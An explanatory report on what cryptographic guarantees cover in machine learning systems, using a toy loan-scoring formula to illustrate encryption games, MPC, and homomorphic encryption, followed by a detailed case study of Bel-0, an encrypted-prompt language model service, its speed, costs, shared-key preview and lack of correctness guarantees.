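# Confidentiality and other security goals when cryptography protects machine learning systems

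## Security goals and what a cryptographic guarantee covers

Cryptography studies methods for communicating and computing in the presence of an adversary. Its oldest use is to keep messages secret. Since the 1980s cryptographers have added tools that let a computer work on data it cannot read, let several organisations compute a joint result without pooling their records, and let one party prove to another that it ran a given program. Companies and researchers now apply these tools to machine learning, where the data may be medical records, the model may be expensive property, and the two often have different owners.

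The guarantee a cryptographic tool provides is usually narrower than the words "secure" and "private" suggest. A hospital can encrypt its query to a model and still get bad advice, and a provider can prove that it ran a particular program even if the program is useless. Much of the confusion about these guarantees comes from treating separate goals as one, so this section defines the goals first.

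### The stages of a machine learning system

A machine learning system starts with data, such as records, images or text, often with labels. Training searches for numbers, called weights or parameters, that make a model's predictions fit that data. Once the weights are fixed, the operator deploys the model. In this last stage, called inference, users send inputs, which for a language model are prompts, and the model returns answers.

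Different organisations often run different stages of machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) points out that, particularly with generative AI, one group may collect the data, another may train the model, and others may host it and build applications on it. Each group sees something the others might want to hide and can damage something the others rely on.

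A very small model will serve as the worked example. A lender scores loan applicants with

s(x) = 3x1 − 2x2 + 1

where x1 is the applicant's yearly income and x2 the applicant's existing debt, both in tens of thousands of dollars. The lender approves anyone who scores 10 or more. The weights are 3, −2 and 1. An applicant with x = (4, 2) scores 12 − 4 + 1 = 9, and the lender refuses the loan.

### Six goals

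A security goal is only definite when it names someone and an act of which that person must be incapable.

| Goal | Who must be unable to do what | In the lending example |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | A named party cannot learn the contents of data or a model beyond what it is meant to receive | The company that hosts the lender's servers cannot learn that x = (4, 2) |
| Integrity | Nobody can change data or a model file without detection | Nobody on the network can turn x1 = 4 into x1 = 12 unnoticed |
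| Correct computation | Whoever runs the agreed program on the agreed input cannot pass off a different output as its result | The host cannot report 12 when the formula gives 9 |
| Output privacy | Someone who sees a result, or a trained model, can learn little about any one person's data | A reader of the weights cannot tell whether a certain past borrower's record helped to set them |
| Robustness | Someone who chooses inputs to make the model fail cannot push it into unacceptable behaviour | An applicant cannot win approval by moving a loan into a relative's name |
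| Availability | Nobody can stop the service or protocol from finishing and delivering a result when needed | A rival cannot leave applicants without an answer |

Even the small model is not robust. If the applicant shifts 10,000 dollars of debt to a relative, x2 drops from 2 to 1 and the score rises to 11, although nobody has tampered with a file and the host has computed the formula correctly.

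Poisoning is an attack that corrupts training data or updates to change the trained model. It can leave a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs with a secret trigger. An adversarial input is one altered or written to make a finished model give a wrong or forbidden output. Model extraction means recovering a model's weights or behaviour from its answers or protocol messages.

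Accuracy is missing from the table on purpose. A model can be inaccurate with no attacker anywhere near it.

### Confidentiality as a game

Cryptographers define secrecy with a game between an attacker and a challenger who holds the secret key. The game makes precise how much an eavesdropper must learn before it counts as a leak, which the everyday meaning of secrecy leaves open. For public-key encryption, where anyone can encrypt but only the holder of the secret key can decrypt, the game runs as follows.

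1. The challenger generates a pair of keys and gives the attacker the public one.
2. The attacker encrypts whatever it likes, then hands over two messages of equal length, m0 and m1.
3. The challenger tosses a fair coin, encrypts m0 or m1 accordingly, and sends back the ciphertext.
4. The attacker computes for as long as it can afford and guesses which message is inside.

A blind guess is right half the time, so the attacker's advantage is the distance between its success rate and one half, |Pr[correct guess] − 1/2|. The scheme counts as secure if every attacker with feasible computing time has a negligible advantage, one that shrinks faster than 1/p(n) for every polynomial p as the key length n grows.

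The definition is strong because the attacker picks the messages. If the ciphertexts revealed only whether an applicant's income is above 50,000 dollars, an attacker could submit (4, 2) and (12, 2) and win every time. A scheme that meets the definition therefore hides every such partial fact, at least from anyone without the computing power to break it. Encryption must also be random, because if the same message always gave the same ciphertext, the attacker could encrypt m0 and compare the result with the ciphertext it received.

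The game requires messages of equal length because ordinary encryption does not hide how long a message is. The attacker only reads, so the four steps do not test whether it could change the message.

### Secrecy without integrity

The one-time pad shows how different the two goals are. It combines each bit of a message with one bit of a random key, giving 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ. The applicant's income, x1 = 4, is 0100 in binary, and the key 1011 turns it into 1111.

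An eavesdropper who intercepts 1111 learns nothing about the income, even with unlimited computing power, because each of the sixteen possible four-bit messages has exactly one key that encrypts it to 1111, and all sixteen keys are equally likely. In a version of the game where the sender uses a secret key once, the attacker's advantage against this scheme is exactly zero.

Now the attacker flips the top bit in transit, and 1111 becomes 0111. The lender decrypts with 1011 and gets 1100, which is 12. With x2 = 2, the score is now 36 − 4 + 1 = 33 instead of 9, and the lender approves a loan that it would have refused. The attacker never learned the income or the key. It only had to guess, reasonably, that the income was below 8, because then flipping the top bit adds 8.

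An encryption scheme is malleable if someone can turn a ciphertext into another one that decrypts to a related message. *Secure Multiparty Computation for Privacy-Preserving Data Mining* (Lindell and Pinkas, 2009) gives the example of a sealed auction, where under some encryption schemes a bidder can convert a rival's encrypted bid of $100 into a valid encrypted bid of $101 without learning the amount. Malleability is useful in other settings. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) relies on it to let a server compute on data it cannot read, by transforming the ciphertexts in a controlled way.

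In a harder version of the game, the attacker may also ask for the decryption of any ciphertext except the challenge. The pad fails this version because the attacker can submit the altered 0111, learn that it decrypts to 12, and conclude that the original was 4. Cryptographers have proved that passing this harder game is equivalent to being non-malleable against the same attacker, so a strong enough notion of secrecy rules out this sort of tampering. FHE cannot pass it because FHE is designed to let others compute on ciphertexts.

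Even with a non-malleable public-key scheme, anyone can encrypt x1 = 12 under the lender's public key and substitute it for the applicant's message. To detect the substitution, the lender needs a separate tool, such as a digital signature, a value that lets anyone check who approved a file and whether it has changed since.

### Semi-honest and malicious parties

So far the attacker has been an outsider on the network. In machine learning, the more interesting attacker is often a participant. Private inference, for example, runs a model without revealing the client's input to the server or the model's weights to the client. The applicant, as client, and the lender, as server, have to exchange messages, and each is a potential attacker of the other.

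A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn from what it sees. For example, a semi-honest lender sends every message correctly but keeps a copy of everything it receives and later searches the copies for the applicant's income. A malicious party may depart from the protocol in any way, such as by sending malformed messages designed to make the applicant's software reveal information, or by stopping halfway through.

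Semi-honest security, though weak, covers accidental leaks and the case where an honest operator's stored records later fall into the wrong hands. Designers also use semi-honest protocols as the base for stronger ones. Semi-honest security is a poor fit where a participant could gain from cheating without being noticed. Covert security sits between the semi-honest and malicious models. It assumes a party is willing to cheat, but honest parties will catch the cheating with some fixed probability. That can be enough if getting caught has serious consequences.

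A cryptographic guarantee depends as much on how many parties can conspire as on how they behave. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (De Cristofaro, 2020) describes SecureML, in which data owners split their training data between two servers that train a model together. To hide the number 4, for example, an owner might give 11 to one server and 9 to the other. These shares add up to 20, which is 4 when the count wraps round at 16. Each share alone is a random number. The servers can compute on their shares, but if they combine them they can recover the data, and nothing in the mathematics prevents this.

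Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan (2026), in the MIT course *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, list four assumptions that cryptographic guarantees usually rest on: some computational problem is hard, not everyone colludes, some physical fact holds, or a piece of hardware is trustworthy. The one-time pad needs no hard problem, but it needs a fresh random key as long as the message. Nearly everything else in practical use depends on at least one of the four.

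### The trusted party as a yardstick

Secure multiparty computation (MPC) protocols let several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Lindell and Pinkas list five desirable properties for such a protocol: each party learns only its prescribed output, the output is correct, cheaters cannot base their inputs on those of honest parties, cheaters cannot block delivery of the result, and cheaters cannot obtain a result while withholding it from the others.

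They do not use the list as a definition, because a list may omit something that a new application needs, and it is hard to see at a glance that it rules out every attack. The standard definition starts from an imaginary setting in which all parties give their inputs to an incorruptible trusted party, who computes an agreed function f and gives each participant its prescribed result and nothing else. Cryptographers call this the ideal functionality. A real protocol, which has no trusted party, is secure if an attacker can do no more harm in it than in the imaginary setting.

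The precise version uses a simulator. For every attacker A on the real protocol there must exist a simulator S that deals only with the trusted party, such that

(what A sees, honest parties' outputs) ≈ (what S produces, honest parties' outputs)

where ≈ means that no feasible computation can tell the two sides apart. The idea behind it is that if someone who saw only the prescribed result could have made up the entire transcript, then the transcript taught the attacker nothing beyond that result. The honest parties' outputs appear on both sides so that the definition covers correctness along with secrecy.

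When an attacker controls half or more of the parties, no general protocol can guarantee that everyone gets a result, or that the attacker won't get one first and then quit. Security definitions for this setting therefore allow the attacker to abort. Two-party private inference with one dishonest party always falls in this setting, so availability has to come from other measures, such as contracts or spare servers.

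### What lies outside the guarantee

Cryptographers have shown that, under suitable assumptions, MPC can compute any function f securely. Because this result holds for every f, it does not guarantee that f is a good function to compute. The protocol will also have any problem that would arise if a trusted party computed f.

The first kind of problem is a flaw in f. If a programmer types +2 where the formula should have −2, the applicant with x = (4, 2) now scores 12 + 4 + 1 = 17 and gets the loan, and a trusted party would also have computed 17. In a real model, the flaw is seldom a typing error that somebody can find by reading the code. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) describes an insurer's model trained to classify people as having a high risk of cancer, a high risk of diabetes, or a low risk. If the model receives the records of someone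 who is only nearsighted, it must still choose one of these three classes. Papernot notes that people expect correct answers on inputs nobody has vouched for. A backdoor is also a flaw in f, since a model with a backdoor is a different f.

The guarantee also does not cover badly chosen inputs. An applicant who reports an income of 5 instead of 4 scores 15 − 4 + 1 = 12, and the trusted party cannot know the true figure. Designers can tighten f so that it accepts only an income figure carrying an employer's digital signature. This helps, but it takes more computation and requires trusting the employer. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about programs that fetch data from the web: a system can ensure that a weather report came from a particular site, but not that the report is correct.

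Finally, the guarantee does not cover what f's result reveals. If the lender receives the exact score, 9, and already knows from a payslip that x1 = 4, it can solve 9 = 12 − 2x2 + 1 to find that x2 = 2, the applicant's exact debt. If f returns only "approve" or "refuse", the lender learns from a refusal that 13 − 2x2 is below 10, so x2 is more than 1.5. Both protocols are perfectly secure by the simulator definition, but they reveal quite different amounts about the applicant, entirely because of the choice of f.

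Lindell and Pinkas give a less obvious example, in which two parties with sets of equal size compute the median of the combined set. If one party holds 7, 8 and 9 and learns that the median (the third smallest of the six numbers) is 5, it knows that all three of the other party's numbers are 5 or less. Lindell and Pinkas therefore treat deciding which functions are safe to compute and computing them securely as separate problems, and MPC solves only the second. The main tool for the first is differential privacy (DP), a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the distribution of an output.

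### How others name the goals

Different fields use the same words for different security goals. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in March 2025, sorts attacks on machine learning by what the attacker wants: availability breakdown, integrity violation or privacy compromise. For generative AI, it adds misuse enablement, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on a system's outputs.

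In that taxonomy, an integrity violation is any deliberate interference that makes a system perform against its intended objectives and in line with the attacker's. This definition is much broader than the one given above. If somebody sticks a label on a stop sign and a car's vision model reads it as a speed limit sign, NIST counts that as an integrity violation. This report classes it as a failure of robustness, with integrity intact, because no file or camera image was altered.

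"Privacy compromise" is also a broad heading. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that the traditional security term is "confidentiality", but explain that their field has come to use "privacy" for both the theft of a model's weights and the exposure of its training data. In line with the argument about f's result, they warn that cryptographic methods can keep data confidential during training, but people who query the finished model may still extract information about that data. None of the four headings quite fits a provider that secretly runs a cheaper model than the one it sold. Allen and colleagues call this problem one of computational integrity, which corresponds to correct computation in this report, and distinguish it from the integrity of the input data.

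In his April 2025 talk *AI and Trust*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier called AI a confidentiality problem but "much more an integrity problem". In his 2025 essay *The Age of Integrity* (Schneier on Security), he argues that most attacks on AI systems are integrity attacks, and that integrity is the biggest security problem for anyone building one. His examples are stickers on road signs and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read.

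This claim about where the damage will come from is plausible, because many of the best-known attacks on AI manipulate what goes into a model. But Schneier's definition of integrity covers any manipulation of the training data, the model, the input or the output, and even honest mistakes in data, so the claim is partly true by definition. It is also little help in choosing tools, since a signature will detect an altered model file but won't protect against a sticker put on a road sign to fool the model.

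### Two views of cryptography's scope

According to De Cristofaro, cryptography in machine learning aims at confidentiality rather than privacy, two terms that people often confuse. Confidentiality means that one party keeps chosen information hidden from others by design. Privacy means protection against unintended leakage, where an adversary infers something sensitive through an interaction that the system was meant to allow. Encrypted computation does not limit what its output reveals, so De Cristofaro turns to differential privacy and other methods to protect privacy.

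MIT CSAIL's *Machine Learning and Cryptography* describes research that aims to use cryptographic modelling and tools to give machine learning systems "privacy, verifiability, and reliability". In a talk abstract, the MIT cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan (2026) writes that cryptography can contribute mechanisms that protect a weak party from a much more powerful adversary, and a habit of turning vague ideas, such as privacy or fairness, into definitions that people can prove things about.

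De Cristofaro is right on the narrow point. The ideal functionality returns f's result, so a protocol that restricted what that result reveals would be computing a different function. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan would not dispute this. They say in their own lecture that a proof of correct training on given data does not make a model accurate, robust, aligned or fair. Some of the disagreement is about terminology. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan teach DP as part of cryptography and machine learning, while De Cristofaro treats it separately, even though DP has the same form as a cryptographic definition, with an adversary and a bound on what that adversary can infer.

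Whether the cryptographer's method can achieve goals like robustness remains an open question, though there is some evidence that it can in some cases. Vaikuntanathan, in *Cryptography and AI*, reports a result on embeddings, the lists of numbers that a trained network computes so that similar pictures get nearby lists. Apple's NeuralHash of 2021 used embeddings to compare pictures on a phone with a database. An attacker may want to give two similar pictures distant embeddings to evade a match, or give two unrelated pictures nearby embeddings to frame someone.

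The proposed defence passes the embedding through a second map h that shortens a list of n numbers to m numbers. The map is robust if no feasible attacker, even one who knows all of h, can find two lists x and y for which h multiplies the distance between them by more than α or less than β. Multiplication by a random matrix is not robust over arbitrary real numbers, because a matrix that shortens lists must send some nonzero list to zero, and routine linear algebra finds it. That attack no longer works if the lists may contain only whole numbers between −b and b. Under this restriction, Vaikuntanathan and three co-authors prove robustness with a ratio α/β of at most about bn/m.

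The proof needs a new assumption, that a certain problem about random matrices is hard, because the field's standard assumptions do not seem to be enough. It also covers only distances between lists of numbers, so experiments must still test whether the trained network gives similar pictures nearby lists. The theorem therefore secures one component against every feasible attacker but leaves the learned part about as secure as it was before. The wider programme's results on robustness seem similar.

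Vaikuntanathan acknowledges that much work remains. Cryptographers are used to starting from theory and assuming the worst, while machine learning is empirical and optimistic, and the two fields have different models, goals and adversaries. Alignment concerns whether a model's goals match those of the people it serves. Researchers have produced a series of attacks on it but have not yet agreed on a definition that could be used in a proof.

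## Bel-0: a language model that runs on encrypted prompts

On 30 November 2026 the Belgian company Belfort released Bel-0, a chat service that runs a language model on prompts its own servers cannot read. The model is Llama 3.1 8B, whose 8 billion weights Meta has published. The user's device encrypts the prompt, the server runs the model on the ciphertext, and the device decrypts the answer. Belfort's chief executive promises that neither Belfort nor the cloud provider can see the prompt or the answer (De Poorter, 2026, *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*). This is a promise of confidentiality against the server, as defined earlier, and Bel-0 uses FHE to keep it.

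### Encrypting a loan application

An FHE scheme consists of four procedures: key generation, encryption, evaluation (computing on ciphertexts) and decryption. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *FESC*, write the requirement as

Dec(Eval(f, Enc(x))) ≈ f(x)

The client encrypts x, the server applies f to the ciphertext, and the client decrypts the result. The decrypted value should equal f(x), give or take a small error.

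The lending model is simple enough to run this way by hand. An applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 1 should score 3·4 − 2·1 + 1 = 11. All the arithmetic below is modulo 1000, so only the remainder after dividing by 1000 counts.

1. The applicant's device picks a secret key, k = 7, and keeps it.
2. To encrypt a number m, the device picks a random number a and a small random error e, and computes b = 7a + 20m + e. The ciphertext is the pair (a, b). For the income, a = 123 and e = 1 give b = 861 + 80 + 1 = 942. For the debt, a = 45 and e = −1 give b = 315 + 20 − 1 = 334.
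3. The lender's server receives (123, 942) and (45, 334). It triples the first pair to get (369, 826), doubles the second to get (90, 668), and subtracts, which leaves (279, 158). To add the constant 1, it adds 20 to the second number. The result is (279, 178).
4. The device computes 178 − 7·279 = −1775, which is 225 modulo 1000. It divides by 20 to get 11.25 and rounds to 11.

The server applied its formula without seeing 4, 1 or 11. This works because adding two ciphertexts adds the messages inside them, and multiplying a ciphertext by 3 triples its message.

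The same operations also act on the errors. The result carries an error of 3·1 − 2·(−1) = 5, so the device found 225 instead of 220. The factor of 20, called the scale, leaves a gap between neighbouring messages, so rounding removes any error smaller than 10. If the server tripled the result again, it would get (837, 534), which decrypts to 675 and rounds to 34 instead of the correct answer, 3·11 = 33. Cryptographers call the error noise, and its growth limits how long a server can keep computing.

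### The lattice assumption

Noise makes the server's work harder, but the scheme would be insecure without it. Suppose the device left out e, and someone who knew the applicant's income saw the ciphertext (123, 941). They could subtract 80 and solve 123k = 861 modulo 1000, which has only one solution, k = 7. With the noise included, they must solve an equation whose right-hand side is off by a small, unknown amount.

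In this toy scheme, the attacker can try all thousand keys. A real scheme replaces k and a with long lists of numbers, so each ciphertext gives a noisy equation in many unknowns. The standard elimination method taught in school adds multiples of one equation to another, but this also adds up the errors, which hide the answer long before all the unknowns are eliminated. The assumption that no feasible method does much better is called learning with errors. It is an assumption about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, because finding the key amounts to finding the grid point nearest to a given position.

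Most practical schemes store the lists as the coefficients of polynomials, which saves space and time. To decrypt, one still subtracts the key times the random part from the other part, as in step 4 (Collège de France lecture slides, 2025).

Nobody has proved the assumption. Engineers choose the sizes so that the best known attacks would need about 2^128 steps, the security level that Belfort states for Bel-0.

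### Multiplication and bootstrapping

The lending formula only multiplies encrypted numbers by weights the server knows, but a language model also has to multiply encrypted numbers by each other. Without rounding, the two ciphertexts above decrypt to 81 and 19, and their product is 1,539. The true product is 4·1 at a scale of 20·20 = 400, or 1,600, so the error has grown to −61. The server can divide by 20 to return to the old scale, which gives about 77 instead of the exact 80.

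The number 1,539 is too large for a modulus of 1,000, so multiplication must start with a larger modulus. Dividing by 20 afterwards also divides the modulus by 20. A ciphertext can therefore go through only a fixed number of multiplications in a row before its modulus is too small for another. Cryptographers call the number of multiplications it has left its level.

Multiplication is further complicated because decrypting a product means computing (b1 − a1k)(b2 − a2k), which contains a term in k². To get back to an ordinary ciphertext, the server needs an encryption of k² under k, which the client prepares in advance. Such helper values, called evaluation keys, let the server compute but not decrypt. In Bel-0 they take up about 45 GB for each secret key.

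A large model needs far more successive multiplications than any practical modulus allows, so the server has to refresh its ciphertexts along the way, a process called bootstrapping. In the original version, which Craig Gentry introduced in 2009, the server runs the decryption procedure under encryption, using an encrypted copy of the key, and gets a new ciphertext of the same message.

The scheme in Bel-0 works slightly differently, as the toy example can show. The server takes the pair (279, 178) and treats the modulus as a million. Decryption then gives −1775, which is 225 − 2·1000. This result still contains the message, plus an unwanted multiple of 1000, and nobody without the key can tell which multiple. The server removes it by evaluating, under encryption, a polynomial that approximates taking the remainder modulo 1000. The large modulus that results leaves room for more multiplications,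 but the approximation adds some error.

Bootstrapping uses up many levels. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) uses a 1,763-bit modulus, which provides 13 levels for the model's own work, while each bootstrap uses up 15. Starting with more levels would allow less frequent bootstrapping, but *Bootstrapping is All You Need* (Xiao, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this makes every ciphertext bigger and every operation on it slower.

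### Packing real numbers

Bel-0 uses CKKS, an FHE scheme named after Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song, who published it in 2017. Model weights and the values computed from them are real numbers such as 0.37, and CKKS does approximate arithmetic on these. It doesn't round the noise away at the end, so in the example it would return 11.25. The extra 0.25 counts as a small inaccuracy, like the rounding error in any computer's arithmetic. Real systems use a scale in the trillions instead of 20, so the inaccuracy appears only many decimal places down.

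CKKS can also pack many numbers into one ciphertext. With the settings that Yu and colleagues chose, each ciphertext has 32,768 slots, and one addition or multiplication acts on all of them at once. A lender could put 32,768 incomes into one ciphertext and the matching debts into another, then compute 3c1 − 2c2 + 1 once to score every applicant.

Packing is less convenient when the server has to combine numbers from different slots. Suppose one applicant's ciphertext holds (4, 1). Multiplying it slot by slot with the weights (3, −2) gives (12, −2), but the score is the sum of these two numbers plus 1. The server has to rotate the slots to get (−2, 12), add this to (12, −2) to get (10, 10), and then add 1. Each rotation is slow and needs evaluation keys.

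Most of a language model's arithmetic consists of such sums. The model produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and for each token Llama multiplies a list of 4,096 numbers by large tables of weights. That list fills only an eighth of the slots, so Yu and colleagues fill the rest with copies of it, arranged so that different copies are used for different parts of the multiplication. Multiplying by a 4,096-wide table then takes 52 rotations, compared with 252 for the direct method.

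### Softmax without division

A server computing on CKKS ciphertexts can only add, multiply and rotate, so any function it evaluates has to be a polynomial. Several steps in a language model are not. The best known is softmax, which the model uses in attention, the part of each layer where a token draws information from earlier tokens. The model gives each earlier token a relevance score z and turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

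weight of token i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_n))

Neither the exponential nor the division is a polynomial. A textbook approximation to the exponential is 1 + z + z²/2 + z³/6. At z = 1 it gives 2.67, close to the true value of 2.72. At z = −5 it gives −12.3, while the true value is 0.007, so a token that should get almost no weight would get a large negative one.

Real models produce scores that far out. Yu and colleagues compared three published ways of approximating softmax on Llama-3-8B and found that two were inaccurate because they used this kind of expansion over too wide a range. One had a typical error greater than 1, which is too large to be usable for weights that must lie between 0 and 1. They adopted the third, which was accurate but needed a longer chain of multiplications.

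The server can replace division with repeated multiplication. To find 1/d for a d between 0 and 2, it can set r = 1 − d and compute (1 + r)(1 + r²)(1 + r⁴)⋯. For d = 0.5, the first three factors are 1.5, 1.25 and 1.0625, and their product is about 1.992, close to the exact answer of 2. Each extra factor brings the result closer but uses up more of the ciphertext's levels.

In *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, Park, Park and colleagues ran Llama-2-7B under CKKS and report that large intermediate values in the model reduce the precision of bootstrapping and require higher-degree polynomials, which take more computation to evaluate. *ELLMo* (Guzelhan, Daksha and colleagues, 2026) describes a general conflict between FHE and the design of these models, because packing requires computationally heavy rotations and the nonlinear steps require deep chains of polynomials.

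The approximations need not make the answers worse, though. Yu and colleagues tested whether Llama-3-8B could tell if two sentences mean the same thing, and measured 71.6 per cent accuracy with their approximations, against 71.3 per cent for the ordinary model. The model's score for predicting Wikipedia text was the same to two decimal places. *Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts* (Faisal, 2026) reports a similar test of Bel-0 on 1,000 prompts and 304,061 tokens, in which the encrypted model chose a different token from the ordinary one 0.028 per cent of the time. That is about 85 tokens, so at least nine prompts in ten produced no difference. The test shows that encryption preserves the model's behaviour, including its mistakes.

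### Choosing the next token

Each pass through the model's layers produces a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the system must pick a token and feed it back in. Finding the highest score takes comparisons, which are not polynomials either. Many earlier systems avoided the problem by sending the encrypted scores to the client, who decrypted them, chose a token and sent it back encrypted. This required the client to stay online for every step.

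In *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, Kanpak and Unat (2026) moved the whole generation loop to the server. Their system selects each token under encryption and looks up the list of numbers that represents it, while the client stays offline until the output is ready. They ran it on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million weights. Bel-0 also chooses tokens under encryption, but it uses a model about 65 times larger and streams each token to the user as it appears. Belfort calls Bel-0 the first large language model to run entirely on encrypted data. Kanpak and Unat's paper is dated eight weeks earlier, so the claim holds only if GPT-2 small doesn't count as a large language model.

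When generating text, ordinary language models store some results for each earlier token in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. (These keys are unrelated to encryption keys.) Most encrypted systems in 2025 had no such cache because their packing methods assumed a fixed number of tokens. Yu and colleagues estimated that, on an ordinary processor, one layer of Llama-3-8B would take almost nine hours per token with one of these methods, and under 14 minutes with a cache added. Their other improvements reduced this to eight minutes, and using a graphics processor (GPU) reduced it to about three seconds.

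The cache grows with every token and takes up far more memory once encrypted. In Yu and colleagues' system, the cache for 1,024 tokens needs about 17 GB, and the weights, in the form needed for multiplying ciphertexts, need hundreds of gigabytes. Bel-0's tightest restriction is its length limit, which is also due to memory. Belfort explains in *Current limitations*, a page published with the preview, that it fixed the total length of prompt and answer at 513 tokens, with at most 128 for the prompt, to keep the cache compact. That is enough for a short question and a one-page answer, but not for a contract or a patient's full file.

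### Speed and cost

FHE has long had a reputation for being slow. Kun (2024), an engineer who works on FHE at Google, wrote that most programmers have heard that it runs programs on encrypted data and that it is too slow to be useful. Google's open-source HEIR compiler translates ordinary programs into FHE operations, and its examples suggest what developers could comfortably run. The neural networks among them are small, such as one that recognises handwritten digits.

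Language models came later and required a great deal of computation. In *EncryptedLLM*, De Castro, Escudero and colleagues (2025) used GPUs to run GPT-2 on an encrypted query. In their 2026 tutorial, *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption*, Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi still judged existing systems far from practical deployment, and the speeds researchers reported that year support their judgment.

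| System | Model | Hardware | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small | One H100 GPU | 544 seconds per token, after 4,630 seconds to process the prompt |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | One A100 GPU | About 97 seconds per token |
| Zhu and colleagues | 12-layer Mamba model | One A100 GPU | 77 minutes to process a 2,048-token document |
| Belfort (Bel-0) | Llama 3.1 8B | Eight B200 GPUs | About 0.6 seconds per token |

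These times measure slightly different things. Yu and colleagues timed the parts of one layer and scaled up. Their total is 32 times the 3.02 seconds for a single layer, so it appears to leave out the choice of the next token, which Kanpak and Unat include. Bootstrapping takes more than half of those 3.02 seconds. Zhu and colleagues avoid it by using FHE for the large multiplications and MPC between client and server for the nonlinear steps, but this requires the client to take part throughout. Their model also replaces attention with a method whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than to the square of that length.

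*Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* encrypts only part of the prompt, which suits a long public document followed by a short private question. This saves less computation than one might expect, because attention combines tokens in pairs, and a value computed from one encrypted and one plain token is itself encrypted.

Bel-0 is clearly the fastest of these systems, even allowing for its eight newer GPUs. Belfort gives its speed as 1.7 tokens per second on the limitations page and "two tokens per second" in the announcement. According to Faisal, the best academic prototype, Sylph, generates 0.083 tokens per second, about a twentieth of the 1.7 figure. Bel-0's first token arrives after 4.8 seconds, and a 100-token answer takes about a minute. The same model without encryption is roughly 70 times faster.

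The cost figures are less certain. Faisal says Bel-0 costs more than 600 times as much as an ordinary model, citing 2,800 tokens per dollar against 5.6 million, but the ratio of those two numbers is 2,000. The 2,800 figure is also Belfort's estimate for a future version in which several users share one GPU. The current preview serves one request at a time on eight GPUs and produces 1.7 tokens per second, or about 6,100 an hour. If each GPU cost $5 an hour to rent, that would be roughly 150 tokens per dollar.

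Belfort recommends Bel-0 for work that can wait, such as classifying documents or summarising records overnight, though with a 128-token prompt the records would have to be very short. It plans a 27-billion-weight model, Bel-1, for 2027, and aims by 2029 to make encrypted AI cheaper than running a model in-house. Bel-1 will have fewer and wider layers, which makes sense because fewer layers mean fewer bootstraps in a row, and wider ones fill more of the slots. It is hard to judge from outside whether this is enough. On its limitations page, Belfort calls most of Bel-0's limits well-known engineering problems, but it also lists speed, model size and cost as "the central research challenges".

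### Who holds the key

Confidentiality in the lending example depends entirely on the number 7 staying on the applicant's device. De Poorter says in the announcement that with Bel-0, too, "only the user holds the key to read the answer". Belfort tells visitors to its demo page that only they can read the answer, and invites them to ask "even what you'd never tell the cloud".

This is untrue of the public preview, although its server does compute on ciphertexts. Belfort states on its limitations page that all users of the preview share one secret key, and that the company has published the seed, the starting number from which software generates that key. Anyone who obtains a preview ciphertext can therefore decrypt it, including Belfort, whose servers receive all of them.

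Belfort discloses this shortcut and warns people, in both the announcement and the demo page, not to enter real sensitive data. On the limitations page, it explains that the server needs a separate 45 GB set of evaluation keys for every secret key. Faisal adds that generating a user's keys takes about an hour, which is longer than most people would wait to try a demo. Belfort says that testers have already run Bel-0 with their own keys and that future releases will give each user or organisation their own key. The preview is good evidence that encrypted inference on this scale works at the stated speed, but the public cannot yet use Bel-0 as a private service.

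Even with individual keys, users will still have to trust the software that handles them, because it has access to both the unencrypted prompt and the secret key. When that software is delivered as code in a web page, as in the preview, the company that promises not to read the prompt also supplies the program that encrypts it, and could change that program on any visit. A customer with serious secrets would want client software that someone outside the company had inspected. Encryption also doesn't hide the time, size and network address of each request from the server.

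What the server cannot see, it also cannot police, so a provider has no way to check an encrypted prompt for forbidden requests.

### A valid ciphertext of the wrong answer

Belfort states that Bel-0 guarantees the confidentiality of the data but not the correctness of the computation. The server could run a different model and return a valid encryption of its output.

The lending example shows how easy this is. Suppose the server uses a weight of 2 for income instead of 3. It computes 2·(123, 942) − 2·(45, 334), adds 20 to the second number, and returns (156, 236). The applicant's device calculates 236 − 7·156 = −856, which is 144 modulo 1000, divides by 20 to get 7.2, and rounds to a score of 7. The agreed formula gives 11, so the applicant should have got the loan, but (156, 236) looks as genuine as the correct pair, (279, 178). The server could also ignore the application and return (0,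 140), which decrypts to 7 whatever the key is.

Belfort argues that the lack of a proof of correct computation is no weakness of encrypted computing, since conventional cloud AI services don't offer one either. The comparison is fair, but encryption doesn't stop a provider from substituting a cheaper model. Zero-knowledge proofs could show that the computation was correct, but they would add computing time.

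Encryption makes one simple check more effective. Because Llama 3.1 8B is public, a customer can rerun some prompts on an ordinary copy and compare the answers, which should almost always match if both copies choose tokens by the same rule. The server cannot read the prompts, so it can't pick out those that look like tests and answer only those correctly. If it cheated on one request in ten, a customer who rechecked 20 at random would catch it about 88 per cent of the time. The check doesn't work for a proprietary model because the customer has no copy to run.

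### What a decrypted result can give away

Ordinary CKKS ciphertexts can also reveal a model's weights to the client. The applicant knows the random numbers 123 and 45, which their own device chose, and gets back a pair that starts with 279. The only whole numbers between −10 and 10 that satisfy 123u + 45v = 279 modulo 1000 are u = 3 and v = −2, which are the lender's weights. To keep its formula secret, a lender must add a fresh encryption of zero to the result before returning it, with enough extra noise to hide the traces of the weights. Bel-0 doesn't need this step because Llama's weights are public.

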